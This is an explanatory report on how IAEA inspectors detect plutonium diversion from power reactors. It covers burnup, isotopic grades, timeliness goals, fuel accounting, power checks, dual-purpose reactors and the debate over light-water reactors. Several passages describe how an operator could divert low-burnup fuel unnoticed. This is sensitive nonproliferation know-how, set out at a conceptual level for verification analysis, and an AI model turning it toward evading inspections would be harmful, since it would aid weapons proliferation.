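# Detecting Plutonium Diversion from Power Reactors: Burnup, Fuel Accounting and Antineutrino Monitoring

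## What inspectors must establish about a power reactor

A nuclear power reactor splits uranium atoms to generate heat for electricity, and this also produces plutonium, which stays in the fuel. Most operators treat the plutonium as waste and a few recycle it as new fuel, but a State that separates it has material for nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore sends inspectors to power reactors to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These verification measures are called safeguards.

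### Plutonium as a by-product

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that keeps the reactor going. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a slow neutron, it usually splits, releasing heat and two or three neutrons. On average, one of these must cause another fission to sustain the chain reaction. Many of the others are absorbed by uranium-238, which seldom splits in this way and instead becomes uranium-239. Over a few days, two radioactive decays turn the uranium-239 into plutonium-239. The operator cannot prevent this, so any core containing uranium-238 makes plutonium for as long as it runs.

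Some of the new plutonium fissions in the core and adds to the plant's output. Some absorbs another neutron without splitting and becomes plutonium-240, and further captures produce plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. Plutonium in fuel removed early is therefore mostly plutonium-239, while fuel that stays in the core for years accumulates a good deal of the heavier isotopes.

Burnup measures how much use fuel has had, expressed as the heat energy released per tonne of heavy metal (uranium and plutonium), in megawatt-days per tonne (MWd/t). A tonne of fuel that gives off 30 megawatts of heat for 1,000 days reaches 30,000 MWd/t. *Plutonium Isotopics*, a paper from about 1997 by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, gives typical values of 33,000 MWd/t for pressurised-water reactors and 7,500 MWd/t for heavy-water reactors such as the Canadian CANDU.

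An electricity company wants high burnup because fuel and shutdowns cost money, while a weapons programme prefers low burnup because it yields purer plutonium-239. Both could use the same reactor, but they would differ in when they remove the fuel and where they send it, and an inspector can check both. A 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor (the most common kind, cooled with ordinary water) discharges roughly 200 kg of plutonium a year, inside spent fuel that nobody can handle without heavy shielding.

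### Removed fuel and unreported fuel

The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists three objectives for a State that has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the State. The third objective extends far beyond any single plant. At the reactor itself, inspectors must establish whether anyone has removed declared fuel and whether anyone has irradiated material that the operator did not report.

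Diversion is the removal of declared fuel. For States with full safeguards, the IAEA defines it as removal from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so an inspector who cannot find a fuel assembly does not have to show that it went to a weapons laboratory. The agency also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a large amount is removed at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up over an accounting period.

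Irradiating unreported material is undeclared production, which the IAEA classes as misuse of the facility. The IAEA gives the example of someone placing undeclared uranium targets in a safeguarded reactor and removing them after irradiation. Every declared assembly would still be where it should be, and the fuel accounts would balance. Counting the fuel can therefore show whether any has been removed, but it is nearly useless for detecting unreported material. To detect it, inspectors need to know how the plant is built, how it ran, and what went into and out of the core.

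Inspectors also have to allow for deception. The glossary's list of concealment methods includes tampering with cameras and seals, falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel, borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection, and obstructing inspectors' access. Most safeguards practice can be understood as a response to these methods. Inspectors check the operator's records against the fuel, and check both against instruments that the operator does not control.

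### What the agreements permit

An inspector's authority depends on which agreements the State has signed. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, States without nuclear weapons undertake to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the State's territory or under its control. This includes material the State should have declared but did not, so the agency may check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

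Other arrangements are narrower. Item-specific agreements, such as those of India and Pakistan, apply only to the facilities, material and equipment they name. The five nuclear-weapon States of the NPT (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary offer agreements, under which each State lists eligible facilities and the IAEA selects some of them. Two reactors of identical design can therefore be under very different scrutiny, and IAEA inspectors may never visit one of them.

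The Additional Protocol supplements these agreements. In the early 1990s, the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some States with comprehensive agreements showed how much the IAEA had concentrated on declared sites. The agency responded with a reform programme, and its Board of Governors approved the model text of the protocol in 1997. A State with a protocol in force gives the agency access to more places and provides more information, for instance on uranium mines and on exports of heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite.

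Most of the measures the protocol adds apply outside the reactor site, but they still change the inspector's task inside it. A weapons programme cannot use spent fuel until it has been reprocessed to separate out the plutonium. If the IAEA has good grounds to believe that a State has no hidden reprocessing plant, a late or incomplete check on its spent fuel is less alarming. The agency uses this reasoning to reduce inspections at certain facilities in States where it has found no sign of undeclared activities.

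### Eight kilograms, and how soon

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA plans around a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive device. For plutonium this is 8 kg, as the 2022 glossary confirms. The figure includes an allowance for unavoidable processing losses, so it is not a critical mass. It counts all the plutonium present, whatever the isotopes. By this measure the 1,000-megawatt reactor above discharges about 25 significant quantities a year.

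The other planning figure is time. Under the Safeguards Criteria, verification rules the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995, inspectors worked to timeliness goals of one month for unirradiated plutonium, such as that in fresh mixed uranium-plutonium oxide fuel, and three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. The goal was longer for ordinary fresh fuel, which is low-enriched uranium and contains no plutonium.

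These goals derive from the conversion time, an estimate of how long a State would need to turn diverted material into metal weapon components. The IAEA still publishes estimates of one to three weeks for mixed-oxide fuel and one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. They rest on the pessimistic assumption that every necessary facility already exists and works. The three-month goal for irradiated fuel matches the upper end of its range. The one-month goal for fresh plutonium fuel is slightly longer than the upper end of its range, which helps explain why the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office called its adequacy debatable.

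The safeguards concepts in the 2022 glossary include the conversion times and a "timeliness component" of the inspection goal, but not the one-month and three-month figures. The omission reflects the IAEA's gradual replacement of the Safeguards Criteria with State-level approaches since the early 2000s. The Criteria prescribed the same checks for every facility of a given type, on the premise that any State might be able to convert diverted material. Under the State-level approaches, IAEA analysts identify the technically plausible paths by which a particular State could acquire one significant quantity, without judging whether it intends to. They then set performance targets for each path based on six factors, including the State's fuel cycle, the quality of its own accounting system and its record of cooperation. A target might be a required probability of detecting the diversion of one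 significant quantity within a given period.

The three-month timeliness goal for spent fuel therefore no longer applies uniformly to every power reactor in the world, but the IAEA still uses the old goals as targets that it can adjust to the State. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 30 July it reminded Iran by letter that its timeliness goal for one significant quantity of high-enriched uranium was one month, and that verification was overdue. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General's report of that November, equates timeliness goals with performance targets that set the frequency and intensity of verification. It cites the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014), which the agency wrote to explain the new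 concept to its member States.

### Whole items and unbroken records

Fuel at a reactor is easier to account for than material at a plant that handles powder or liquid, because inspectors can count it. The fuel comes in sealed metal rods, which the manufacturer groups into assemblies (or, for CANDU reactors, short bundles) that stay intact from delivery to storage. Inspectors count and identify these items, a method called item accountancy. At a plant that handles powder or liquid, every measurement has an error that can conceal a small loss. Counting whole items avoids this error, so it can't conceal a missing assembly.

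Inspectors are away from the reactor most of the time, and identifying an assembly once does not establish where it is six months later. They therefore rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that verified material has not been moved, replaced or altered. Seals and cameras maintain that record between visits. If the record is interrupted, inspectors have to verify the material again, which can be slow for spent fuel under metres of water and close to impossible for fuel inside a closed core.

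The difficulty of keeping the record depends largely on how the operator refuels. A light-water reactor is refuelled off-load, which means it shuts down, typically every one to two years, so that staff can open the vessel and replace part of the fuel. Nobody can reach the core between shutdowns, so inspectors can concentrate on the opening of the vessel and on the storage pool. A CANDU reactor is refuelled on-load, with machines that push fresh bundles in and spent ones out while the plant runs at full power. These small bundles leave the core week after week, and operators routinely decide how long each one stays there. Inspectors therefore have to track a continuing flow of fuel, and the IAEA has developed special instruments for this.

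### The conclusions for 2025

Each year the IAEA publishes a Safeguards Statement with its findings for every State where it applied safeguards. The strongest finding, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in a State remained in peaceful activities. For this, the State must have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA must have found no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities elsewhere. The weaker finding covers only declared material.

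In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 States and drew conclusions for 179 of them, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the Statement. Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. Of the 182 States with comprehensive agreements, 138 also had an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of these. For the other 63, it confirmed only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activities. It reached the same conclusion about declared material in 32 States without a protocol.

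The IAEA also reported 75 broader conclusions for 2024. Eleven States received no conclusion because they still have an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends much of the normal reporting for States with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA explained in a 2025 report that the old version does not even require them to submit an initial inventory. This gap hardly concerns power reactors, because a State that operates one does not qualify for the protocol.

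In Ukraine, which has power reactors, the agency confirmed the peaceful use of declared material and found nothing to raise a proliferation concern. However, conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of the material, so the agency could not draw the broader conclusion, as the European Union noted with regret in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

In Iran, the IAEA could not reach a conclusion even about some of the declared material. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said in a joint statement that the unverified stock includes 440 kg of high-enriched uranium (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The IAEA had acknowledged in November 2025 that it had lost continuity of knowledge at the attacked facilities. Inspectors did return to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August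 2025 and several times that autumn. More recently, the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported in *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen* that Tehran was declining for now to discuss resuming inspections, and that Bushehr had lately been the only site open to the agency. The power reactor has thus remained the best-inspected part of a programme about which the IAEA can otherwise confirm very little. A clean result at a reactor should therefore not be taken as a conclusion about the State as a whole.

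### Grades of plutonium and the test of 1962

Specialists classify plutonium by its share of plutonium-240, which roughly indicates how long the fuel was in the core. Weapons-grade plutonium has no more than about 7%. Reactor-grade plutonium, which power reactors usually produce at normal burnup, starts at 18 or 19%, depending on the definition. The US Department of Energy calls the range in between fuel-grade. These categories are conventions set by weapons officials, and they have changed. Until the early 1970s the US used only two, and anything above 7% counted as reactor-grade.

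This terminology is central to a long dispute over whether plutonium from power reactors is usable in weapons. In 1977 the United States announced that it had successfully tested a nuclear device made from "reactor-grade" plutonium in 1962. The Department of Energy added in 1994 that the yield was below 20 kilotons, but it has never disclosed the isotopic content, in line with its policy on specific weapons and tests. In 1962 "reactor-grade" could cover plutonium with barely more than 7% plutonium-240. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office cites suggestions that the material was what would now count as fuel-grade, probably near the weapons-grade end. Nobody outside the US government can confirm or rule this out without the isotopic figures, but if it is right, the test demonstrated much less about the spent fuel of a modern power station than the 1977 announcement implied.

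The IAEA classes all plutonium, whatever its isotopic mix, as direct-use material, meaning that it needs no further enrichment or irradiation before use in an explosive. This includes plutonium still inside spent fuel. The only exception is plutonium with 80% or more of the isotope plutonium-238, a specialised material for heat sources. The Australian paper explains that fast neutrons can split every plutonium isotope, so in theory a device is possible with any grade, though perhaps one of unpredictable yield. The agency defines a significant quantity as an amount for which it cannot exclude the possibility of an explosive device. That standard is deliberately low, so the figure is 8 kg for nearly every isotopic mix. The rule is also practical, because with a sliding scale, inspectors would have to establish the isotopic content of a missing assembly before they knew how serious its loss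 was.

The Australian paper argues that debate over what is possible with reactor-grade plutonium has crowded out the question of what a State would choose, though it does not claim that reactor-grade plutonium is harmless. It notes that the United States itself went to some trouble to avoid fuel-grade plutonium in its weapons, and infers that a diverter would look for the lowest burnup available. It therefore calls for shorter timeliness goals and a higher probability of detection for low-burnup plutonium. The added burden would have been modest, because in October 1996 nearly 97% of the plutonium in safeguarded spent fuel from light-water reactors had a burnup above 15,000 MWd/t, and only about 800 kg, or 100 significant quantities, was below 10,000 MWd/t. The case still looks persuasive, but the 2022 glossary keeps a single significant quantity of 8 kg for plutonium and does not vary its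 conversion times by grade.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement does not forbid a State to produce weapons-grade plutonium, provided that it declares the material and keeps it in peaceful use. The Australian paper gives the example of North Korea, which might have gone on accumulating such plutonium "with legal impunity" if it had complied fully with its agreement, and been free to leave the NPT later. The paper proposed an international ban on separating plutonium at or near weapons grade, because safeguards can verify where material is today but can reveal little about what a government will want in ten years.

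Low burnup gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, but it does not by itself establish a violation. First cores normally produce some low-burnup fuel, and so do breakdowns. In the early 1970s, the utility that ran Dresden-2, a power reactor in Illinois, unloaded its entire first core early because fuel rods were leaking. The fuel held a few hundred kilograms of plutonium, 89 to 95% of it plutonium-239.

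## How burnup shows in the plutonium and in the running of the plant

When an operator removes fuel early, the plutonium contains less of the heavier isotopes and the plant uses more fuel for the same electricity. An outsider can check both effects. Nuclear physics determines the plutonium's composition, and the amount of fuel used depends on how much heat each tonne produces.

### From uranium-238 to plutonium-242

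When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 with a half-life of about 24 minutes and then into plutonium-239 with a half-life of about 2.4 days, according to *Colloquium*, a 2019 review of neutrino detectors by Bernstein, Bowden and other physicists and nuclear engineers. Both steps are beta decays, in which a neutron in the nucleus becomes a proton and the nucleus emits an electron and an antineutrino. Nearly all the neptunium decays within a few weeks, so plutonium production follows the reactor's power with only a short delay.

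Most plutonium-239 nuclei that absorb a neutron split, but between a quarter and a third become plutonium-240 instead. Plutonium-240 hardly fissions in an ordinary power reactor. The plutonium-241 that forms from it fissions readily, and only the nuclei that absorb a neutron without splitting become plutonium-242.

The longer fuel stays in the core, the less pure its plutonium-239 becomes. Let F be the fuel's neutron exposure, the number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre of it. At first the amount of plutonium-239 grows in proportion to the exposure, as aF, where a reflects how readily uranium-238 captures neutrons. Plutonium-240 can form only from plutonium-239 that is already present, so it grows with the square of the exposure, as ½abF², where b reflects how readily plutonium-239 captures a neutron without splitting. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is then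 about ½bF, so doubling a short exposure doubles the ratio.

This approximation fails as the exposure lengthens. Fission and capture remove plutonium-239 at a rate proportional to the amount present, so the core eventually destroys it almost as fast as it makes it, while the heavier isotopes keep accumulating. Fuel that stays in the core for its full life therefore holds more plutonium per tonne than fuel removed early, but a smaller share of that plutonium is plutonium-239.

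The plutonium's composition continues to change after discharge. Plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years into americium-241, a strong source of X-rays and gamma rays. Published compositions normally refer to the day the fuel left the core, so an inspector comparing them with older fuel has to correct for decay since discharge.

### What ordinary spent fuel contains

The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office compiled typical compositions for six types of power reactor. Its table includes both kinds of light-water reactor, pressurised-water and boiling-water. CANDU is a pressurised heavy-water reactor, and the row for older gas-cooled reactors corresponds to Britain's Magnox type. The RBMK is the Soviet graphite-moderated design used at Chernobyl.

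| Reactor type | Burnup (MWd/t) | Pu-239 (%) | Pu-240 (%) | Pu-241 (%) | Pu-242 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-cooled, older type | 3,600 | 77.9 | 18.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Pressurised heavy-water | 7,500 | 66.4 | 26.9 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Advanced gas-cooled | 18,000 | 53.7 | 30.8 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| RBMK | 20,000 | 50.2 | 33.7 | 10.2 | 5.4 |
| Boiling-water | 27,500 | 59.8 | 23.7 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| Pressurised-water | 33,000 | 56.0 | 24.1 | 12.8 | 5.4 |

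Heavy-water fuel has less than a quarter of the burnup of pressurised-water fuel, yet its plutonium contains slightly more plutonium-240. This is partly because CANDU reactors burn natural uranium, which contains 0.7% uranium-235, while light-water fuel contains several per cent. With fewer easily split nuclei in each tonne, natural uranium needs a larger neutron exposure to release the same heat, and that exposure turns plutonium-239 into plutonium-240. In light-water fuel, more of the plutonium-240 has also turned into plutonium-241.

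Burnup is therefore a useful guide to plutonium quality within one reactor type but a poor guide for comparing types. On the Australian figures, plutonium stops being weapons-grade at about a seventh of normal burnup in a pressurised-water reactor, about a fifth in a heavy-water reactor and a little over a quarter in an older gas-cooled reactor. A commercial operator who removed fuel from any of these reactors early enough to obtain weapons-grade plutonium would give up most of the energy the fuel normally yields.

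Normal burnup also depends on the fuel. The Hindu's *Use of enriched uranium in PHWRs proposed* described an Indian plan to raise the uranium-235 content of fuel for future heavy-water reactors to 1.1%, which would allow a higher burnup than the 6,700 to 7,000 MWd/t that the country's existing ones reached on natural uranium. An inspector therefore has to compare a plant's burnup with what is normal for its own design and fuel.

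### Heat, time and tonnes

Burnup is energy per tonne, so the average for discharged fuel follows from the plant's heat output:

**average burnup = thermal power × operating time ÷ mass of fuel discharged**

The result is in MWd/t when power is in megawatts, time in days and mass in tonnes. The formula assumes steady operation, in which fuel enters and leaves the core at the same rate and the average age of the fuel inside stays about the same. In the first years after start-up, part of the heat has come from fuel still in the core, and the inspector has to account for that.

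At constant power, burnup can fall only if the reactor discharges more fuel. A CANDU reactor with a thermal power of 2,060 MW generates roughly 700 MW of electricity. At a burnup of 7,500 MWd/t, it discharges 2,060 ÷ 7,500, or about 0.275 tonnes of uranium a day, which is about 14 bundles of roughly 19 kg each. At the same power but one-fifth of the burnup (1,500 MWd/t), it would discharge about 1.37 tonnes a day, or 72 bundles.

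Canadian experience supports the lower figure. Fourteen bundles a day at constant full power comes to about 5,300 a year. Gao and Desta (2016), in *Enhancement of Safeguards Efficiency for CANDU Spent Fuel in Canada*, give about 5,000 a year for each of the country's power reactors. The match is approximate because those reactors differ in size and shut down for maintenance.

At 72 bundles a day, the plant would need about 26,000 fresh bundles a year, or about 500 tonnes of uranium instead of 100. If the fuelling machines replace eight bundles at each visit to a channel, they would have to make nine visits a day instead of about two. Gao and Desta report that spent bundles stay in the pools for seven to ten years before moving to dry storage, but at this rate a pool with room for ten years' normal discharge would be full in two.

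An outsider who knows only how much electricity a plant produced cannot tell these cases apart. Nayyar, Toor and Mian (1997) had this problem when they studied India's reactors outside safeguards in *Fissile Material Production Potential in South Asia*. They used published electricity figures to work out how hard each reactor had run, and from that how much fuel it would have used at a given burnup. At the design value of 6,700 MWd/t, six unsafeguarded heavy-water reactors would have needed about 730 tonnes between 1984 and 1995. At 1,000 MWd/t, they would have needed 6.7 times as much fuel to produce the same electricity.

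India's listed capacity for making fuel was large enough for both cases, so it could not distinguish between them either. The authors did not know whether the fuelling equipment could handle the extra traffic, and they stressed that they had no evidence that India had run its power reactors in this way. An inspector with a reliable count of the bundles entering and leaving would have resolved most of the uncertainty.

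In a light-water reactor, removing fuel early also reduces running time. *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004) describes a typical pressurised-water core with about 75 tonnes of uranium in nearly 200 assemblies. The operator replaces a third of the assemblies about every 18 months, so each normally stays for three cycles. To cut the average burnup to a fifth with reloads of the same size, the operator would have to open the vessel five times as often. If each refuelling took a month, the plant would run 77% of the time instead of 94%. Its output would fall by about a sixth, and the owner would have to buy five times as much enriched fuel for each unit of heat.

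### Why the average is not enough

These signs are obvious when an operator discharges all the fuel early, but faint when only a little leaves early. If 100 of the 5,300 bundles the CANDU discharges in a year come out at 1,500 MWd/t and the rest at 7,500, the average falls to about 7,390 MWd/t, a change of 1.5%. A 1.5% error in the measured thermal power would produce the same result, as would a modest change in how the operator shuffled fuel.

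Some bundles leave the reactor early or with low burnup for legitimate reasons. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office notes that operators of heavy-water reactors remove defective fuel with the same procedures as intact fuel and, for economic reasons, do not put it back. Fuel in the outer channels receives fewer neutrons and comes out with a lower burnup. Burnup also varies along the length of a single light-water fuel rod, so parts of the rod can hold plutonium closer to weapons-grade than the assembly average.

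The United States once ran a Fuel Segregation Program to recover weapons-grade plutonium from assemblies whose plutonium was, on average, only fuel-grade, the intermediate category. A single assembly can therefore contain plutonium of a different grade from its average.

One significant quantity is only 4% of the plutonium a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor discharges in a year. A measurement of the whole core would need to be accurate to considerably better than 4% to give confidence that nothing was missing, and it still would not identify which assembly had been removed. Item accountancy avoids both problems for reactors of any size.

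Bernstein and colleagues also distinguish bulk accountancy, which estimates the contents of the core as a whole, from item accountancy, which inspectors mainly use today. They point out that some advanced designs, such as molten salt reactors, will have no items to count. Inspectors at those plants will have to rely more on bulk measurements, despite their errors. For reactors now in service, the energy balance is best used to test whether the operator's declarations agree with one another.

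### Checking the declared power

The energy balance is only as good as the figure for thermal power, which normally comes from the operator. Operators follow the power from moment to moment with neutron instruments, but as Hassan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026) explain, thermal methods remain the standard for calibrating them. A thermal method measures the heat that the coolant carries away:

**thermal power = coolant mass flow × heat capacity × temperature rise**

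Fishman (2024) describes this measurement for the McMaster Nuclear Reactor in Canada, a 5 MW open-pool research reactor. If 100 kg of water flowed through such a core each second, it would warm by about 12°C, and an error of one degree in the temperature difference would make the calculated power wrong by about 8%. The same principle applies to plants that boil water, but the calculation is slightly longer because much of the heat goes into making steam. The flow is often harder to measure well than the temperature difference.

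The IAEA uses its own version of this instrument in few places. Bernstein and colleagues report that safeguards inspectors monitored reactor operation in real time at only a few research reactors, typically above 25 MW, using an "advanced thermohydraulic power monitor" that measured the coolant flow and temperature rise. At other reactors, inspectors compared the operating records with the declared fuel. *The Thermal Power Calibration of the SLOWPOKE-2 SMR* (Al Anid, 2025), a thesis on a small reactor at Canada's Royal Military College, lists IAEA compliance among the reasons for determining thermal power accurately.

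An inspector can compare a reactor's declared power with the grid company's record of the electricity it received. A power station converts about a third of its heat into electricity, so a reactor that declares a month at full power should have delivered a corresponding amount of electricity. The comparison helps expose overstated power, because the operator has to explain the missing electricity. It is less effective at exposing understated power, because a reactor can produce heat without selling electricity, for instance during commissioning or while its turbine is under repair. Grid output therefore gives a minimum for the heat the reactor produced.

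The other two-thirds of the heat goes into a river, a lake, the sea or the air. Satellites and aircraft with infrared cameras can detect the warm water or the plume from a cooling tower. Bernstein and colleagues cite demonstrations in which such images showed whether a reactor was running and roughly tracked its power. The method depends on the weather, and an analyst has to know where to look because each image covers a limited area. The location of a declared power reactor is known, so heat imagery is suited to confirming a long shutdown or an unexplained period of operation. It would not detect the 1.5% change in the CANDU example.

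Detectors a few hundred metres away can also pick up gamma rays that leave the top of the reactor building and scatter back from the air. This "sky shine" again shows whether the reactor is on.

Two proposals would give inspectors more of the operator's own data. One, Whitlock and Trask's *Operational Transparency*, suggests processing the data that stream from a CANDU's reactor vault into a small set of indicators that a third party could follow in near-real time. The proposal is attractive because the plant already collects the data. Whitlock and Trask acknowledge technical problems, and inspectors would also have to establish that nobody had altered the data on the way.

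PNNL, a US national laboratory, recommended that research reactor operators file "mailbox" declarations more often, ideally directly to the IAEA in Vienna, and that inspectors follow them with short-notice or unannounced visits. An operator who files a declaration before knowing when the inspectors will arrive cannot adjust it to suit the visit. PNNL also wanted new ways to verify a reactor's operating history. Antineutrino detectors offer another way to measure power, without any connection to the plant's pipes or instruments.

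An inspector can use a reactor's power history to set an upper limit on the total plutonium it could have made and, with a fuel count, to calculate the average burnup. Even a perfect power history would not show whether a particular bundle left the reactor early or whether someone irradiated unreported uranium alongside the declared fuel.

### Reactors that served both purposes

Some governments have openly used the same reactors for electricity and weapons plutonium. Britain opened Calder Hall in Cumbria in 1956 and presented it as a triumph of civil nuclear power, though its main purpose was to make plutonium for the British weapons programme. Chapelcross in Scotland followed in 1959 with the same design and purpose. Both plants used Magnox reactors, named after the magnesium alloy around their natural-uranium fuel.

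Britain then built a series of larger Magnox stations for the electricity boards. In 1958 the government announced design changes to some of them so that they could supply military plutonium if needed. At their normal burnup these stations produced plutonium with about 18% plutonium-240, to judge by the Australian table, close to the boundary between fuel-grade and reactor-grade. An observer could have told which stations served the military from the burnup and destination of their fuel, but not from the reactor type alone.

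The N Reactor at Hanford in Washington State is an even closer test of what electricity output can reveal. The US government started it in 1963 to make plutonium, and from 1966 a group of public utilities bought its steam to generate electricity. For part of the 1970s and early 1980s, the government left the fuel in longer and produced fuel-grade plutonium, then returned to weapons-grade. The utilities received steam throughout, until the reactor shut down in 1987. Electricity customers had no way to notice the change, though it would have been immediately clear to anyone with access to the fuel records.

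Both countries were nuclear-weapon States running military programmes, so neither was evading safeguards. Their history shows that dual-purpose operation is practical, but it is little evidence of whether a State under full safeguards could do the same unnoticed. Governments have tended to prefer dedicated reactors when they had the choice. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) concluded that India's weapons plutonium came mainly from a few small dedicated reactors, with a smaller amount from power reactors.

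Much of the reasoning above does not apply to fast breeder reactors. In these reactors, a blanket of natural or depleted uranium surrounds the core, and fast neutrons produce weapons-grade plutonium in it, with only about 4% plutonium-240. This happens during normal operation at full power, so low burnup in the blanket is not a sign of misuse. Bernstein and colleagues add that radiation from the core masks the blanket's, so inspectors have trouble telling from outside whether there is a blanket.

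A Pakistan-focused critique in South Asian Voices (2026) objected that India's prototype fast breeder could produce weapons-grade plutonium and that it is outside IAEA safeguards, so outsiders cannot verify that its use is peaceful. The decisive question for a breeder is what happens to the blanket after it leaves the reactor, and answering it requires access to the fuel.

### The dispute over light-water reactors

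Victor Gilinsky and colleagues set out to correct the view, held by many governments, that light-water reactors are the safest kind to export because they have to shut down before anyone can reach their fuel. Gilinsky had been a commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and his colleague Harmon Hubbard had worked on nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory. They thought the long argument over whether reactor-grade plutonium is usable in weapons had reached a stalemate, and they tried to avoid it.

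That argument concerns fuel that has spent three full cycles in the core, whose plutonium is about 55% plutonium-239. Gilinsky and colleagues observed that a light-water reactor always contains younger fuel as well. At a normal refuelling, a third of the assemblies have been in the core for only one cycle, and over 80% of their plutonium is plutonium-239. At the end of the first cycle after start-up, all the fuel in the core is this young, and its plutonium is about 84% plutonium-239 and 14% plutonium-240. An operator could run the plant normally and would only have to leave this fuel out when reloading the core.

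The composition is not seriously disputed. Plutonium with 14% plutonium-240 is fuel-grade, at twice the plutonium-240 limit for weapons-grade. The authors call it "near-weapons grade", a looser term that makes the difference sound smaller. They cite a classification by Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards. Although he favoured recycling plutonium as reactor fuel, he rated fuel-grade plutonium "practically usable" in explosives. The Australian paper had argued that a State with a choice would look for something purer. That is a reason to expect a diverter to prefer other sources, but it gives no assurance about a State whose only large reactor is a light-water one.

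Gilinsky and colleagues concede that the light-water reactor is "generally preferable" to other power reactors on proliferation grounds. They also concede that running one on repeated short cycles to make weapons-grade plutonium would depart considerably from commercial practice and, in a member of the NPT, would signal a violation. The energy balance supports this second point, because the shutdowns and fuel purchases would be hard to miss.

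Their stronger case is a single removal of one-cycle fuel at an ordinary refuelling. The shutdown and the electricity output before it would be normal, so neither grid data nor heat imagery would reveal anything until the operator tried to restart. Only a check of the fuel could detect the removal promptly. If the operator meant to keep generating, it would have to replace the missing assemblies, and the extra fresh fuel would appear in the accounts.

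Direct replies to the report are hard to find, and responses usually address the wider charge against nuclear power. In *Nuclear Power and Proliferation*, Hore-Lacy gave the industry's view in reply to two other authors. He said it was important to point out when such concerns were misleading or overstated, while supporting the IAEA without reservation. On the other side, the campaign group WISE International cites the Gilinsky report to support its claim that no light-water reactor is proliferation-resistant. It also quotes the Royal Society's 2011 statement that no fuel cycle is "proliferation proof". The statement is true, but it does not help a government choose between reactor types or decide how often to inspect them.

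The main disagreement is about how quickly a State could separate the plutonium after the fuel leaves the site. Defenders of light-water reactors usually argue that a State without a reprocessing plant could not do this quickly. Gilinsky and colleagues replied that a country able to run such a reactor could plausibly build a small hidden plant, although they admitted that the designs they relied on existed only on paper and should be treated with some reservation. If they are right, inspectors have less time to detect a missing assembly than the three months assumed in the detection goal.

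Henry Sokolski of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, which published the report, applied this to IAEA practice in his preface. The agency was then considering inspecting some States annually instead of quarterly, reasoning that a State would need about a year to build a plant. Sokolski objected that this assumed inspectors could tell which States had no hidden plant and would notice a new one in time. He noted that inspectors had missed enrichment programmes in Iraq, North Korea and Libya.

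His examples show that inspectors have overlooked such plants before, but not how likely a hidden reprocessing plant is in a State where the IAEA now has the wider access of the Additional Protocol. The authors wanted more frequent inspections in "countries of concern" rather than everywhere, along with more attention to the low-burnup fuel in storage pools. They admitted that no one had yet found an objective definition of such countries.

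Their argument is strongest where the IAEA knows least about the rest of a State's programme, as in Iran since June 2025. Inspectors have less reason to tolerate a delay in checking the fuel at the Bushehr light-water reactor than in a State for which the IAEA has drawn the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities.

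## Fuel accounting, seals and cameras at reactors refuelled during shutdown

If a light-water reactor runs normally and its operator then keeps back some assemblies at a refuelling, the electricity record will not show it, so inspectors have to check the fuel itself. The IAEA's *Design Measures to Facilitate Implementation of Safeguards* (1998), a guide for companies designing new power plants, explains how inspectors follow the fuel from delivery to storage. The accounting scheme it describes still applies, but the instruments and inspection intervals are dated. In 1998 inspectors mostly collected surveillance recordings by hand and worked to the uniform timeliness goals of the old Safeguards Criteria.

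### Design information and the accounting area

Before any fuel reaches the site, the State fills in a design information questionnaire and attaches drawings of the buildings, fuel stores and fuel routes. Under the 1998 procedures, it sent one version at least 180 days before construction started and another, describing the plant as built, at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. Inspectors then compared the building with the drawings. Among other things, they looked for concealed routes through the walls, because a camera over one exit is of little use if there is a second, undeclared exit.

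The duty to report this early comes from modified Code 3.1, under which a State must start sending design information as soon as it decides to build a facility. The original rule normally required it only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iran stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021. The IAEA reported in November 2025 that, as a result, it had received no early design information on any of the new reactors Iran has publicly announced.

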